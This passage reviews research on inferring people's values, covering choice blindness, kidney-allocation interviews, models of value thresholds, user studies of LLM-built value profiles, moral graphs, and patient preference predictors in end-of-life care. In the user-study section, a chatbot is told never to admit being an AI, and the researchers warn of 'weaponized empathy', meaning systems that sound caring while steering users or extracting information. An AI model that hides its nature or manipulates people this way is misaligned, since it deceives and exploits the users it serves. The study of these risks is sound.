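Other evidence gives Haidt some support. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Björklund reported that keeping people's minds busy left them dumbfounded more often but did not change their judgments or make them easier to persuade. McHugh and colleagues reported further evidence of such an effect in 2023. If people's judgments depended on the reasons they could produce at the time, we might expect distracted people to be less sure of their judgments. But a distracted person may fail to recall a reason that did affect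 her.

### People who justify the opposite judgment

In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with the one they rejected, then ask them to explain their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which people chose which of two faces they found more attractive. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated the effect in a variety of domains.

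Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. They approached people in a Swedish park, and 160 agreed to fill in a survey. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated statements of general principles, and half rated statements about current controversies such as government surveillance of email.

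The first page of the survey had a paper slip lightly glued over some statements. When participants folded the page back, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. A participant who had given 8 to the claim that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now saw her 8 beside the claim that it should be allowed to do so. The experimenters then asked participants to read out three of their answers, including two reversed ones, and explain them.

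Participants noticed 41 percent of the reversals at the time, usually assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The figure rises to 47 percent if it includes cases where people said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three independent raters who judged the explanations without knowing the original answers agreed that 53 percent of participants had clearly argued against their own earlier view at least once.

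Participants missed reversals of strong opinions as well as weak ones. The average undetected reversal moved a person's position by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed 31 percent of reversals when the original rating was at either end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals. Politically active participants did better, but only on the current controversies.

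The effect is even stronger for the kind of data developers use to train reward models. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain each choice. In four rounds per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91 percent of these swaps. They probably cared less about the answers than Hall's participants did about politics, and they couldn't see the answers side by side when they wrote their explanations.

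The results show that people can convincingly invent reasons to fit an answer they only think they gave, though not that they always do. A good match between someone's choice and her explanation is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is true. In the study by Hall and colleagues, explanations fitted reversed answers at least as well as unaltered ones. Raters' estimates from the explanations had a correlation of 0.59 with the original rating when the answer was left alone, and 0.71 with the reversed rating when it was changed.

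But an explanation for the wrong choice can still mention something that matters to the person. Someone who opposes email surveillance may also care about preventing terrorism, and draw on that concern when she defends the opposite position. A researcher could correctly conclude that she values security, but would be wrong to rank it above privacy. In Wu's experiment, some explanations even matched the participants' original answers, although those participants had not reported a swap.

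Hall and colleagues note that their results also fit poorly with Haidt's theory, because if moral judgments came from strong gut feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to the people reading them. They suggest that argument may play a larger part in forming moral opinions than theories based on feeling allow. If so, participants' openness to the other side might also seem less foolish, at least on complicated questions such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

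Explaining a false record of their choices can also change what people want. Taya and colleagues say that people in these experiments have shown an increased preference for the option they originally rejected. So if a researcher misrecords a resident's choice and asks her to explain it, the record could become more accurate because her preference has shifted toward it.

### Interviews about who should get a kidney

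In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they would allocate kidneys. Participants imagined they were helping a hospital committee write its rules. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between three pairs of patients and explained each choice. Two of the pairs were disputed pairs from the stability experiments.

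Ten of the 20 interviewees described thresholds or other rules under which each extra unit of something doesn't count equally. One considered dependents "more binary" than a number, because the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Several counted waiting time only once it passed about five years, after the interviewer told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

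Participants also combined these considerations in different ways. Some gave each patient points for every advantage. Others first compared the patients on the feature they considered most important, and looked at another only if the patients were close on that one. The importance of a feature could depend on the rest of the description. Two people counted only young dependents, or dependents of a patient young enough that the dependents were likely to be young too.

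People sometimes gave different reasons for considering the same feature. Some favoured patients who had waited longer because their need was more urgent, others because they had suffered longer, and others because it was fair to respect the queue. A large weight on waiting time would fit the choices of all three groups, although only the last group cared about the queue itself.

During the interview, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that a patient's ability to work should be irrelevant, but then began to see it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients could change their answers. Keswani and colleagues interpret the changes as learning, since people seemed to discover reasons as they talked. That is plausible, but the choice-blindness experiments raise the possibility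 that explaining a choice creates a reason for it.

People found it hard to describe their own method. When shown five decision strategies, many said adding up weighted features was closest to what they did, but they couldn't give precise weights. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Their comments on particular patients were more informative, but each person made only three choices, which is too few to test whether they followed the rules they described.

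### A rule that no set of weights can follow

Suppose a participant combines two of the rules from the interviews. She gives a patient 2 points for having any dependents and 1 point for having waited at least five years, and chooses the patient with more points. A researcher who doesn't know her rule fits a linear model to three of her choices, and the fitted model gives 7 points for each dependent and 1 point for each year of waiting.

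| Choice | Patient A | Patient B | Her rule (A, B) | Linear model (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 dependent, 1 year | No dependents, 7 years | 2, 1 | 8, 7 |
| Second | No dependents, 7 years | No dependents, 3 years | 1, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Third | 1 dependent, 5 years | 1 dependent, 1 year | 3, 2 | 12, 8 |
| New | 2 dependents, 1 year | 1 dependent, 7 years | 2, 3 | 15, 14 |

The linear model fits all three past choices, but for the new pair it predicts A, while her rule gives B. In both the first pair and the new one, A has one more dependent than B and has waited six fewer years. A linear model's prediction depends only on these differences, so it must be the same patient both times, whatever the weights. Her rule can favour different patients because a first dependent matters to her but a second does not.

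If she did choose B, the researcher might dismiss her answer as noise, like the inconsistency people show on close calls, even though she had followed her rule exactly. The model would also misdescribe her values, since it implies that she would always favour a larger family over a smaller one if nothing else differed.

### Models built to follow such rules

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that can learn thresholds from a person's choices. The model first converts each feature of a patient into points, using a separate curve for each feature that can rise steadily, level off or jump at a threshold. It then adds up each patient's points and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between the two totals. The curve for one feature can also depend on the value of another, so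 the model can represent someone who cares about dependents only when the patient is young.

In the example above, the right curve for dependents gives 0 points for no dependents and 2 points for one or more, and the curve for waiting time jumps from 0 to 1 point at five years. In the new pair, A gets 2 points and B gets 3, so the model predicts a 73 percent probability that B is chosen.

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on 15 people from the first stability study and 40 from the second, fitting it separately to each person. They also created five simulated participants who followed rules taken from the interviews. The table gives the average percentage of held-out choices that each kind of model predicted correctly.

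| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a linear model | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Random forest, which combines many trees | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Two-stage model | 90 | 90 | 89 |

For real people, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than the linear one. Choices between most randomly drawn pairs probably don't depend on where someone's thresholds lie, and people's inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be.

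The simulated participants are more useful for judging whether the model finds the right rule, because the researchers knew which rules these participants followed. One gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, with some random noise. The two-stage model predicted 76 percent of this participant's choices and the linear model 74 percent, but the two-stage model described the participant much better. Only its curves rose in the right places, at one dependent and after six years.

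For one real participant, the two-stage model suggested that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and that years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. It predicted 78 percent of that person's choices, compared with 76 percent for the linear model. This difference is smaller than the variation between repeated tests, so the choices alone give only weak support for the two-stage model. Cousins and colleagues say user studies are still needed to find out whether people understand and trust such models.

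Cousins and colleagues' method also assumes that people choose consistently. For example, it assumes that the order of the patients doesn't matter, and that someone's choices between A and B and between B and C determine how likely they are to choose A over C. Real people sometimes violate both assumptions. The researchers acknowledge that the model may therefore describe how someone would like to decide instead of how they do decide. This may be an advantage for an assistant meant to help people apply their own principles, but it makes the model less suitable for studying their mistakes.

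### Trusting reasons or choices

The stability experiments are a problem for any method that treats a single answer to a close question as someone's settled view. Researchers who trust choices can ask disputed questions again on another day and record how often the person gives each answer. Those who trust reasons should also ask twice, since people can change their minds about what matters within a single interview. In the Dutch energy survey, the method that ranks reasons above choices lets one sentence cancel a value's link to a policy, with no way to check whether the participant would write the same sentence a week later.

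The main lesson of the dumbfounding studies is that researchers who infer values from stated reasons shouldn't treat an unmentioned value as unimportant, because the students Royzman studied withdrew reasons they still believed. Inferring values from choices avoids this error, but it doesn't distinguish a student who fears the siblings will be hurt from one who thinks incest is wrong in itself.

Choice blindness is a reason to collect some explanations before people choose. The Dutch participants wrote reasons only for policies they had already given points to, so they had an answer to defend. A council could first ask people what matters in each policy, including what counts against it, and then ask them to assign points. Relying on choices alone wouldn't avoid the problem, because people who don't notice that a recorded choice is wrong won't correct it.

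The kidney interviews suggest using people's reasons to decide which choices to ask for next. If someone says that she counts dependents as a yes-or-no matter, the researchers can test this by offering her the new pair from the table. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the probability that she chooses B is 73 percent under her rule and 27 percent under the linear model, so each choice of B multiplies the odds in favor of her rule by 2.7. If the two started out equally likely, three choices of B would make her rule about 20 times as likely as the linear model. The researchers would need to spread these questions over several days or vary the patients, so that she doesn't just repeat her first answer from memory.

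## User studies: people judging models of their own values

Few studies so far have let people check a description of their own values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people inspect and criticise what a language model had inferred about them.

### A month of conversation with a chatbot

The participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. They filled in the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire that Poole and Jahanbakhsh also used. Over several weeks, they texted a chatbot called Day, sending it 159 messages on average. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to act as a close friend and never admit to being an AI.

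Day's basic instructions didn't mention values, because the researchers wanted them to come up naturally. But Gemini 2.5 Pro read each person's earlier chats and wrote a strategy for the next one. In one version of its prompt, the researchers asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values", so the conversations may have been more probing than small talk.

Each participant then gave a two-hour interview. It began with a map of topics from their own chats, which 18 of the 20 agreed was accurate. Next, the participants rated four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Two questions were the same for everyone, and the other three were questions the participant would ask a potential friend. The table gives the average ratings.

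| What the model used to write the answer | Wealth and its responsibilities | Community or individual freedom | The participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random value scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's apparent views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Answers based on weeks of chat were only slightly better than answers based on 19 numbers from a questionnaire. Answers based on random scores also did fairly well, partly because they were agreeable and general enough to suit almost anyone. The chat-based answers beat these random ones by 1.1 to 1.6 points, and that gap is a better guide to what the model had learned than a rating of nearly 5. Participants also judged tone and opinion together, so an answer could get a high rating for sounding like them while misstating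 what they thought.

### How well the inferred values matched the questionnaire

In the last part of the interview, participants saw how Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered all 57 questionnaire items on their behalf, using only the chats. Its answers matched theirs exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. Two random answers on the six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44 percent of the time. When Yun and colleagues combined the answers into scores for the 19 values, the model's scores and the participants' had a rank correlation of about 0.58.

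Results varied widely around these averages from one value to another. The researchers also calculated a kappa for each value, weighted so that larger misses count more. It was 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement, but only 0.08 for the security of society and 0.07 for "face", which means protecting one's public image. For independence of thought it was 0.01, even though the model came within one point on three quarters of those items. As with the digital twins, the model's answers could be close without showing who cared more about a value than other people did.

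The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this came from its training data. The chat topics may also have contributed, since only 6 percent were about culture, while everyday talk about jobs and plans gives plenty of evidence that someone likes to make their own decisions. The model could easily underestimate how traditional someone is if they keep religious customs but don't discuss them.

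### What participants objected to

Several complaints were about conclusions the model drew from what participants hadn't mentioned. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, and the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. Other participants thought the model read too much into details. It gave one participant a low score for wanting wealth, citing a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch, and he called the connection "super forced".

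The model also confused values that look alike in conversation. A woman who had described herself as embarrassed to exist got a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, but she had given herself a 3, saying she didn't much care what other people thought of her. A man who enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot got a 5 for wanting power over people, but said he was only curious. Another participant accepted what the model had inferred from conversations about her job, but pointed out that her job was only part of her life.

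The questionnaire was not always right either. One woman realised that she had misread some items, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale. A third had rated caring for nature 5, while the model gave her 2. She decided that the model's score made some sense, because she cared about nature but did little to protect it. Both scores could be reasonable, hers as a measure of how much nature matters to her and the model's as a measure of how much that affects what she does.

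### Why conviction is not accuracy

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 7 agreed that it can have them. Some of the 13 may have thought so before the study, and the question was about AI in general rather than this model. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their own values, 15 preferred the one from their questionnaire and 5 preferred the model's. At least 8 people therefore agreed that AI can understand human values even though they preferred the questionnaire's chart to the model's.

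The explanations may have persuaded people more than they should have. The model wrote its reasons in the first person, often in the participant's own style. The man who had rated his country's security 5 read that it was "not really something I think about" and began to agree. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have been persuaded by a fluent sentence based on no evidence. Researchers could test for this by writing equally fluent explanations for scores they know to be wrong and seeing how many people accept them. Yun and colleagues didn't do this, and they say their study measures people's perceptions, not whether the model was right.

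The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system sounds caring but aims to steer people or extract information from them. An accurate model of someone's values makes this easier, since a system can reflect those values perfectly while acting against the person's interests. People can often guess at another person's motives, but can't easily check a company's objectives from text on a screen. Seventeen of the 20 participants worried about companies building value profiles. The study did not test whether such a system could manipulate anyone, so the warning rests on the interviews and how readily some participants adopted the model's view of them.

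Yun and colleagues suggest making it harder for users to simply agree with the system. It could ask for the user's own view first, give reasons against its conclusion as well as for it, and link each claim to the messages it is based on. Such links would have helped the man who doubted his own answer about security, because the system would have had no message to show him.

### Correcting the model while building it

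Participants in that study saw the model only after it was finished. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) involve the person from the start. In their first study, they asked 21 people what counts as respectful behaviour in a simple computer game where characters pick apples and collect garbage on a grid divided into four orchards. Each person watched a few contrasting examples and explained whether the main character had behaved respectfully.

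A language model then guessed which features the person was using, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others. The person said which ones mattered and why, and could go back over the examples if their definition had changed. Seven of the 21 people did.

The system next selected the example with the most uncertain classification. It measured uncertainty as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities it gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 90 and 10 percent give an uncertainty of 0.2, and 55 and 45 percent give 0.9, so the system would use the second example for its next question. Finally, the language model classified new examples with the whole conversation as input. It served as that person's reward model, using a written record of their reasons instead of fitted weights.

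A second study used the same method with nine people, on dilemmas from the Moral Machine. The table compares the method with three alternatives. Scores for the first study are the average of the accuracy on respectful examples and the accuracy on disrespectful ones, so guessing would score 50.

| Model | Respect in the apple game | Driverless-car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model after a reflective dialogue | 68 | 65 |
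| Language model with explained examples but no dialogue | 59 | 53 |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59 | 79 |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48 | 77 |

People's definitions of respect varied widely. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. This helps explain why the pooled network did no better than guessing in the first study. Participants agreed more about the car dilemmas, where the pooled network did almost as well as the personal ones.

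The dialogue improved the language model in both studies, but in the second, on car dilemmas, an ordinary network trained on 30 labels did far better. The conversation in that study took more than 18 minutes on average, even though, as Blair and colleagues emphasise, their method needs only four to six examples. People labelled 50 dilemmas in about 12 minutes, so 30 labels would take about seven. In the study of respect, the 16-minute conversation was worth the extra time. The language model was GPT-3.5, and a current one would probably make better use of the same conversation.

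The higher scores also don't show that the dialogue uncovered values people already had. At least five participants in the first study reconsidered their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions, and everyone labelled the test examples after the dialogue. If the system suggests that collecting garbage is respectful and the person adopts the idea, the transcript will predict the labels they give after the dialogue better than those they would have given before it.

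Blair and colleagues accept this, because they think people often construct their preferences when they face an unfamiliar situation. That is reasonable for a game nobody has played before. For abortion or religion, a researcher would want to know whether people still held the new view a few weeks later, and whether different suggestions would have led them to a different one.

### Value cards and the moral graph

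Interviews can also come before a group decision. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of Moral Graph Elicitation with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Participants considered how a chatbot should respond to three deliberately divisive messages, including one from a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion.

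The method defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, provided that attending to them is part of living well for that person and not just a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects something she values.

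A language model interviews each participant about their past choices until it can write a *value card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to. The cards can distinguish values that share a name. For honesty, one card might list doubts about the evidence for a claim, another ways the listener could misunderstand, and a third the bodily sense that one's words are true. The cards are more structured than the free-form value profiles that Edelman and colleagues later criticised.

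Participants then see pairs of cards and say which is wiser in a particular situation. One card is wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that situation, because it captures what mattered about the other or balances it against something else. Suppose one card for the girl's message is about helping her make her own choice, and another is about helping her find people with more life experience. If a participant thinks the second also covers what was important about the first, the graph gets an arrow from the first to the second, labelled with that situation. The arrow could point the other way in a different situation.

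Each arrow is another pairwise comparison, so the designers still need a rule for when participants disagree about which card is wiser. But participants compare reasons instead of answers, and anyone can read the comparison and object. A card from a small group can also rank highest if other people recognise it as wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues report that this often happened with cards from people who had relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion.

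In the study, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. These figures are high for such divisive topics and show that people accepted the process, which matters if an AI company wants to use the result. They don't show that the cards can predict anyone's choices.

The interview may also leave out part of what a participant believes. Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately turn slogans such as "Abortion is Murder" into accounts of personal choices, because opponents can relate to these more easily. In one of their examples, a conservative position becomes a card about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and experience. A participant who thinks abortion is wrong might sincerely endorse that card and feel represented by it, even though it omits the belief that matters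 most to them and that their opponents reject.

### Predicting one half of an autobiography from the other

*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested descriptions of people who could not comment on them. The study used 14 autobiographies, including those of Saint Augustine and the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša, and split each in half. Software turned one half into a roughly 5,000-word description of how the author tends to reason and react. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the description, then predicted how the author would respond to situations from the other half.

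Five language models compared the predictions with what the author had written and scored them from 1 to 5. They gave 1 for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, 2 for a wrong prediction, 3 for the right general area but the wrong outcome, 4 for roughly the right direction, and 5 for the specific outcome.

For the nine authors Claude knew least about, the description raised the average score by 0.68 points over no information. Reading the whole half of the book raised it by 0.91, but the books were about 25 times as long as the descriptions. None of these nine authors had scored above 2 without information, so the average stayed below 3 in both cases. The description kept most of the useful information in the text, but Claude still typically predicted the wrong outcome.

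Gulaya also gave the model descriptions of the wrong person. For 13 of the authors, the correct description raised the average score by 0.35, a randomly assigned one raised it by 0.15, and one chosen to be as different as possible lowered it by 0.25. The content of a description therefore matters, but a random stranger's description still gave more than two fifths of the benefit. Some of the improvement may come from the model refusing less often, since even a wrong prediction scores higher than a refusal. Gulaya also developed the software, and language models wrote the questions, answered them and judged the answers. Gulaya calls for human raters to check the results.

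A more basic objection is that people write autobiographies in hindsight. An author describing her twenties at sixty knows how things turned out, and may choose episodes that fit the person she became. Both halves come from the same account, so a model can do well by learning how she tells her story, even if she was much less consistent at the time. Gulaya acknowledges that the test is suited to finding this kind of consistency.

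Diaries would make a better test if researchers used entries from before a certain date to predict choices recorded after it. They would need to check when each passage was written. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) notes that a personal archive can contain both a diary entry from the time and a later summary of the same episode. If the earlier material included a later summary, it could reveal what happened afterwards.

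### Past values and changing values

An autobiography may still be a good source for how its author wants to be understood, and philosophers disagree about what a faithful model of someone should represent. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Alberto Giubilini and colleagues propose personal moral advisers that learn from what someone has written. The adviser would track the person's values as they shift and make them explicit, to help the person know themselves better. But an adviser built from someone's past may hold them to that past, a concern known as the Anchoring Problem. The proposed remedy is an adviser that reasons with the user instead of telling them what their record implies.

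Suppose a woman accepted 18 of 20 requests to work at weekends over two years, then refused six of the next eight, all in the last month. A model that counts every decision equally gives a 71 percent chance that she will accept the next request. One that uses only the last month gives 25 percent. The first estimate could be misleading if her priorities have changed, and the second if she only had a bad month. Yun and colleagues worry about the second error, because their chats caught one participant during exam stress and another at a time of social anxiety. A profile could present these temporary states as lasting traits, and people might start to see themselves that way.

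No rule for weighting old and new decisions can settle which model is right about her. Her decisions may have changed because she is ill or because she wants to spend more time with her children, and an adviser can find out by asking her. It could also ask whether she is happy with the change, which her past decisions can't show.

But a conversation meant to clarify someone's values can easily change them, as it did for the participants who adopted the system's suggestions about respect. A model that overestimates how much a traditional person values self-direction might also keep steering that person towards independence while appearing only to ask questions.

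The disagreement partly depends on what the model is for. To predict whether the woman will work next weekend, researchers should use her past, and relying on it is a mistake only if it makes the prediction worse. But when a model is helping her decide, even a perfect forecast that she will say yes gives her no reason to say yes. The Anchoring Problem is therefore a stronger objection to an adviser than to a forecasting model, and it is most serious when someone uses a forecast as advice.

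### Whether approval settles accuracy

People sometimes approve of inaccurate descriptions of themselves. In the choice-blindness experiments, some defended positions they had never taken, and some of Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants preferred a summary of their taste in films even though it predicted their choices no better. People can also reject a description because they dislike it, even if it is accurate. The man who denied wanting power over others may have done this, or he may have been right, and we can't tell which from his denial alone.

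How much a person's approval of a model counts also depends on what the model describes. If it predicts that the solar-panel resident will support a wind farm, her vote shows whether the prediction was right, whatever she thinks of the model. If it infers that she backed the subsidy for her brother's sake, her own account is the best evidence available, but she could be mistaken. If it lists the priorities she wants an assistant to follow, her approval is nearly decisive because those priorities are hers to choose, provided she understands the list and nobody manipulated her into accepting it.

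Researchers could make approval more informative by asking people to write down their priorities before they see the model's version. They could also mix each person's profile with those of four strangers and ask the person to pick out their own. If the profiles contained nothing distinctive, about 4 people in 20 would pick correctly by chance, so 15 correct picks would be good evidence that the profiles distinguish one person from another. Asking again a month later would show whether the person still agrees once the explanation is no longer fresh. All these checks require someone who can read the profile and respond to it, so they can't be used with a patient who has lost the capacity to make decisions.

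## A case in medicine: predicting what a patient would choose

S, a 26-year-old woman, has a cardiac arrest that leaves her with a severe brain injury. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues use this case in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) to ask whether a computer model could help. S can't tell her family what she wants or correct a model that predicts it wrongly.

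Many countries expect her family to make a *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what she would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and a moral claim that others should decide the same way. A predictor can help only with the factual question. The main alternative is to choose whatever is in her *best interests*. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that her preferences matter under that standard too.

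### How often relatives are right

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler draw on their 2006 review of 16 studies. In these studies, patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in hypothetical situations. A surrogate, the person who would decide for them, separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates predicted correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that physicians did worse.

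A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71 percent, with results from 33 to 100 percent. The 2006 review found that discussing treatment preferences did not make surrogates more accurate, but the dementia review includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were 29 percent more accurate on average. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values.

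Surrogates look poor compared with a rule that predicts the majority's answer for everyone, though Earp and colleagues are too harsh in describing them as barely better than chance, if chance means tossing a coin. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates predicted 96 percent of the answers correctly, while predicting "yes" for everyone would have scored 97.5 percent. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

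Couples show the same pattern. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over whose partners had answered the same survey. Three questions were about treatment: whether the partner would want resuscitation in their current health, would forgo life-prolonging measures if recovery was unlikely, and would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. Respondents averaged 1.9 correct answers out of 3. On these questions, 63.3, 94.6 and 59.1 percent of the sample gave the majority answer, so predicting that answer for everyone would score about 2.2 on average. Part of the gap arises because "don't know" answers counted as wrong. But more than 80 percent of respondents believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

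Relatives may also tend to err in the same direction. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compared 218 patients with their families. Prolonging life was a priority in about 52 percent of family responses, compared with 37 percent of patients' responses. Families put less weight than patients on independence (65 versus 88 percent) and on not being a burden (59 versus 75 percent). Meier and colleagues note that surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient. A family that did so here would choose more treatment than the patient wanted.

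### A predictor built from other people's preferences

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in detail a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would first survey many people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and the treatments they would want in various situations. They would then fit a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which preferences. When a patient lost the capacity to decide, clinicians would enter her characteristics and medical situation, and the model would give the probability that she would want a particular treatment.

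Shalowitz and colleagues described a similar system earlier, using the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD who has severe Alzheimer's disease and develops pneumonia. If 90 percent of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that situation, the system would predict that he would refuse them too. Such a predictor is a pooled model that can give different answers for different kinds of people, but it can't identify which 10 percent of these men would want antibiotics.

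Shalowitz and colleagues tested a much cruder version that ignored patients' characteristics. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. When a scenario gave no figures but its description was pessimistic, they counted the rule as predicting refusal. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 percent of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

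The rule and the surrogates may still have been right about different patients. The rule is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority, and a husband or mother may know that the patient is one of them. The comparison used only the percentage correct in each scenario, so it can't show whether combining the two would work better than either alone.

### A predictor built from the patient's own record

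Earp and colleagues propose a *personalised* patient preference predictor, or P4, which would learn from data about one patient. This could include her emails, social media posts, health records and earlier treatment decisions. While still well, she could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments, or make a series of choices between competing considerations, such as length of life and comfort. If she had done none of this, relatives could answer questions about her.

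Developers would then fine-tune a language model on this material, training an existing model further so that its answers reflect the new text. They could give her medical records more influence than, say, her shopping history by training on them more times. Clinicians or relatives would describe the situation and ask the model what she would want. Earp and colleagues hope the model would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision (including how far to involve her family), and how strong and certain those preferences are.

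The two proposals overlap. In one version of the P4, the starting model has already learned from population surveys or health records. In another, much of the information comes from the family. A model of S built that way would reflect the dispute between her husband and her parents.

When Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, some of these researchers were building a P4, but nobody had tested a complete one. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project in Singapore that learns a person's priorities through structured scenarios and is meant to help patients make decisions themselves. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports on a separate project, then still in its conceptual phase, at Harborview, a US hospital. Its researcher, Ahmad,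 aims for models that predict patients' preferences correctly about two thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives do.

### Tests on treatment choices

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a working predictor. The researchers tried to predict who would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the survey that Meier and colleagues analysed. One model used only demographic details. A second added information that a hospital would probably hold, and a third added personal information, including what people considered important at the end of life. All three learned from other participants' answers, and none used a language model trained on the person's own writing.

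The best accuracy was 70.6 percent, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by an AI researcher and a physician, gives approximate figures for the partners and the separate models. The table also includes the majority answer from Meier's smaller sample.

| Method | Correct predictions about CPR |
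|---|---|
| Partners, for about 800 participants | About 58 percent |
| Predicting that everyone wants CPR | About 63 percent |
| Model with demographic details | Above 60 percent |
| Model with personal information added | Above 70 percent |

The best model therefore beat a rule that ignores the individual by about 7 points, a more modest gain than its 12-point lead over partners. Many partners also said they didn't know. The podcast reports that demographic details, such as age and sex, influenced the predictions more than people's stated values did. So even the model with personal information may have worked mostly by identifying what kind of person someone was.

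Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested something closer to the P4 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They created 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. After reading 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 percent accuracy. In another experiment, its accuracy was 53 percent with five sample choices and 64 percent with ten, and the gains were smaller after that.

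Cheng and colleagues consider this comparable to the accuracy of surrogates, but the surrogates in earlier studies answered different questions. The low score with five choices suggests the method may work poorly in hospitals, since few patients will have left even that many clear treatment decisions. The synthetic patients may also have been more or less consistent than the people whose answers they were based on.

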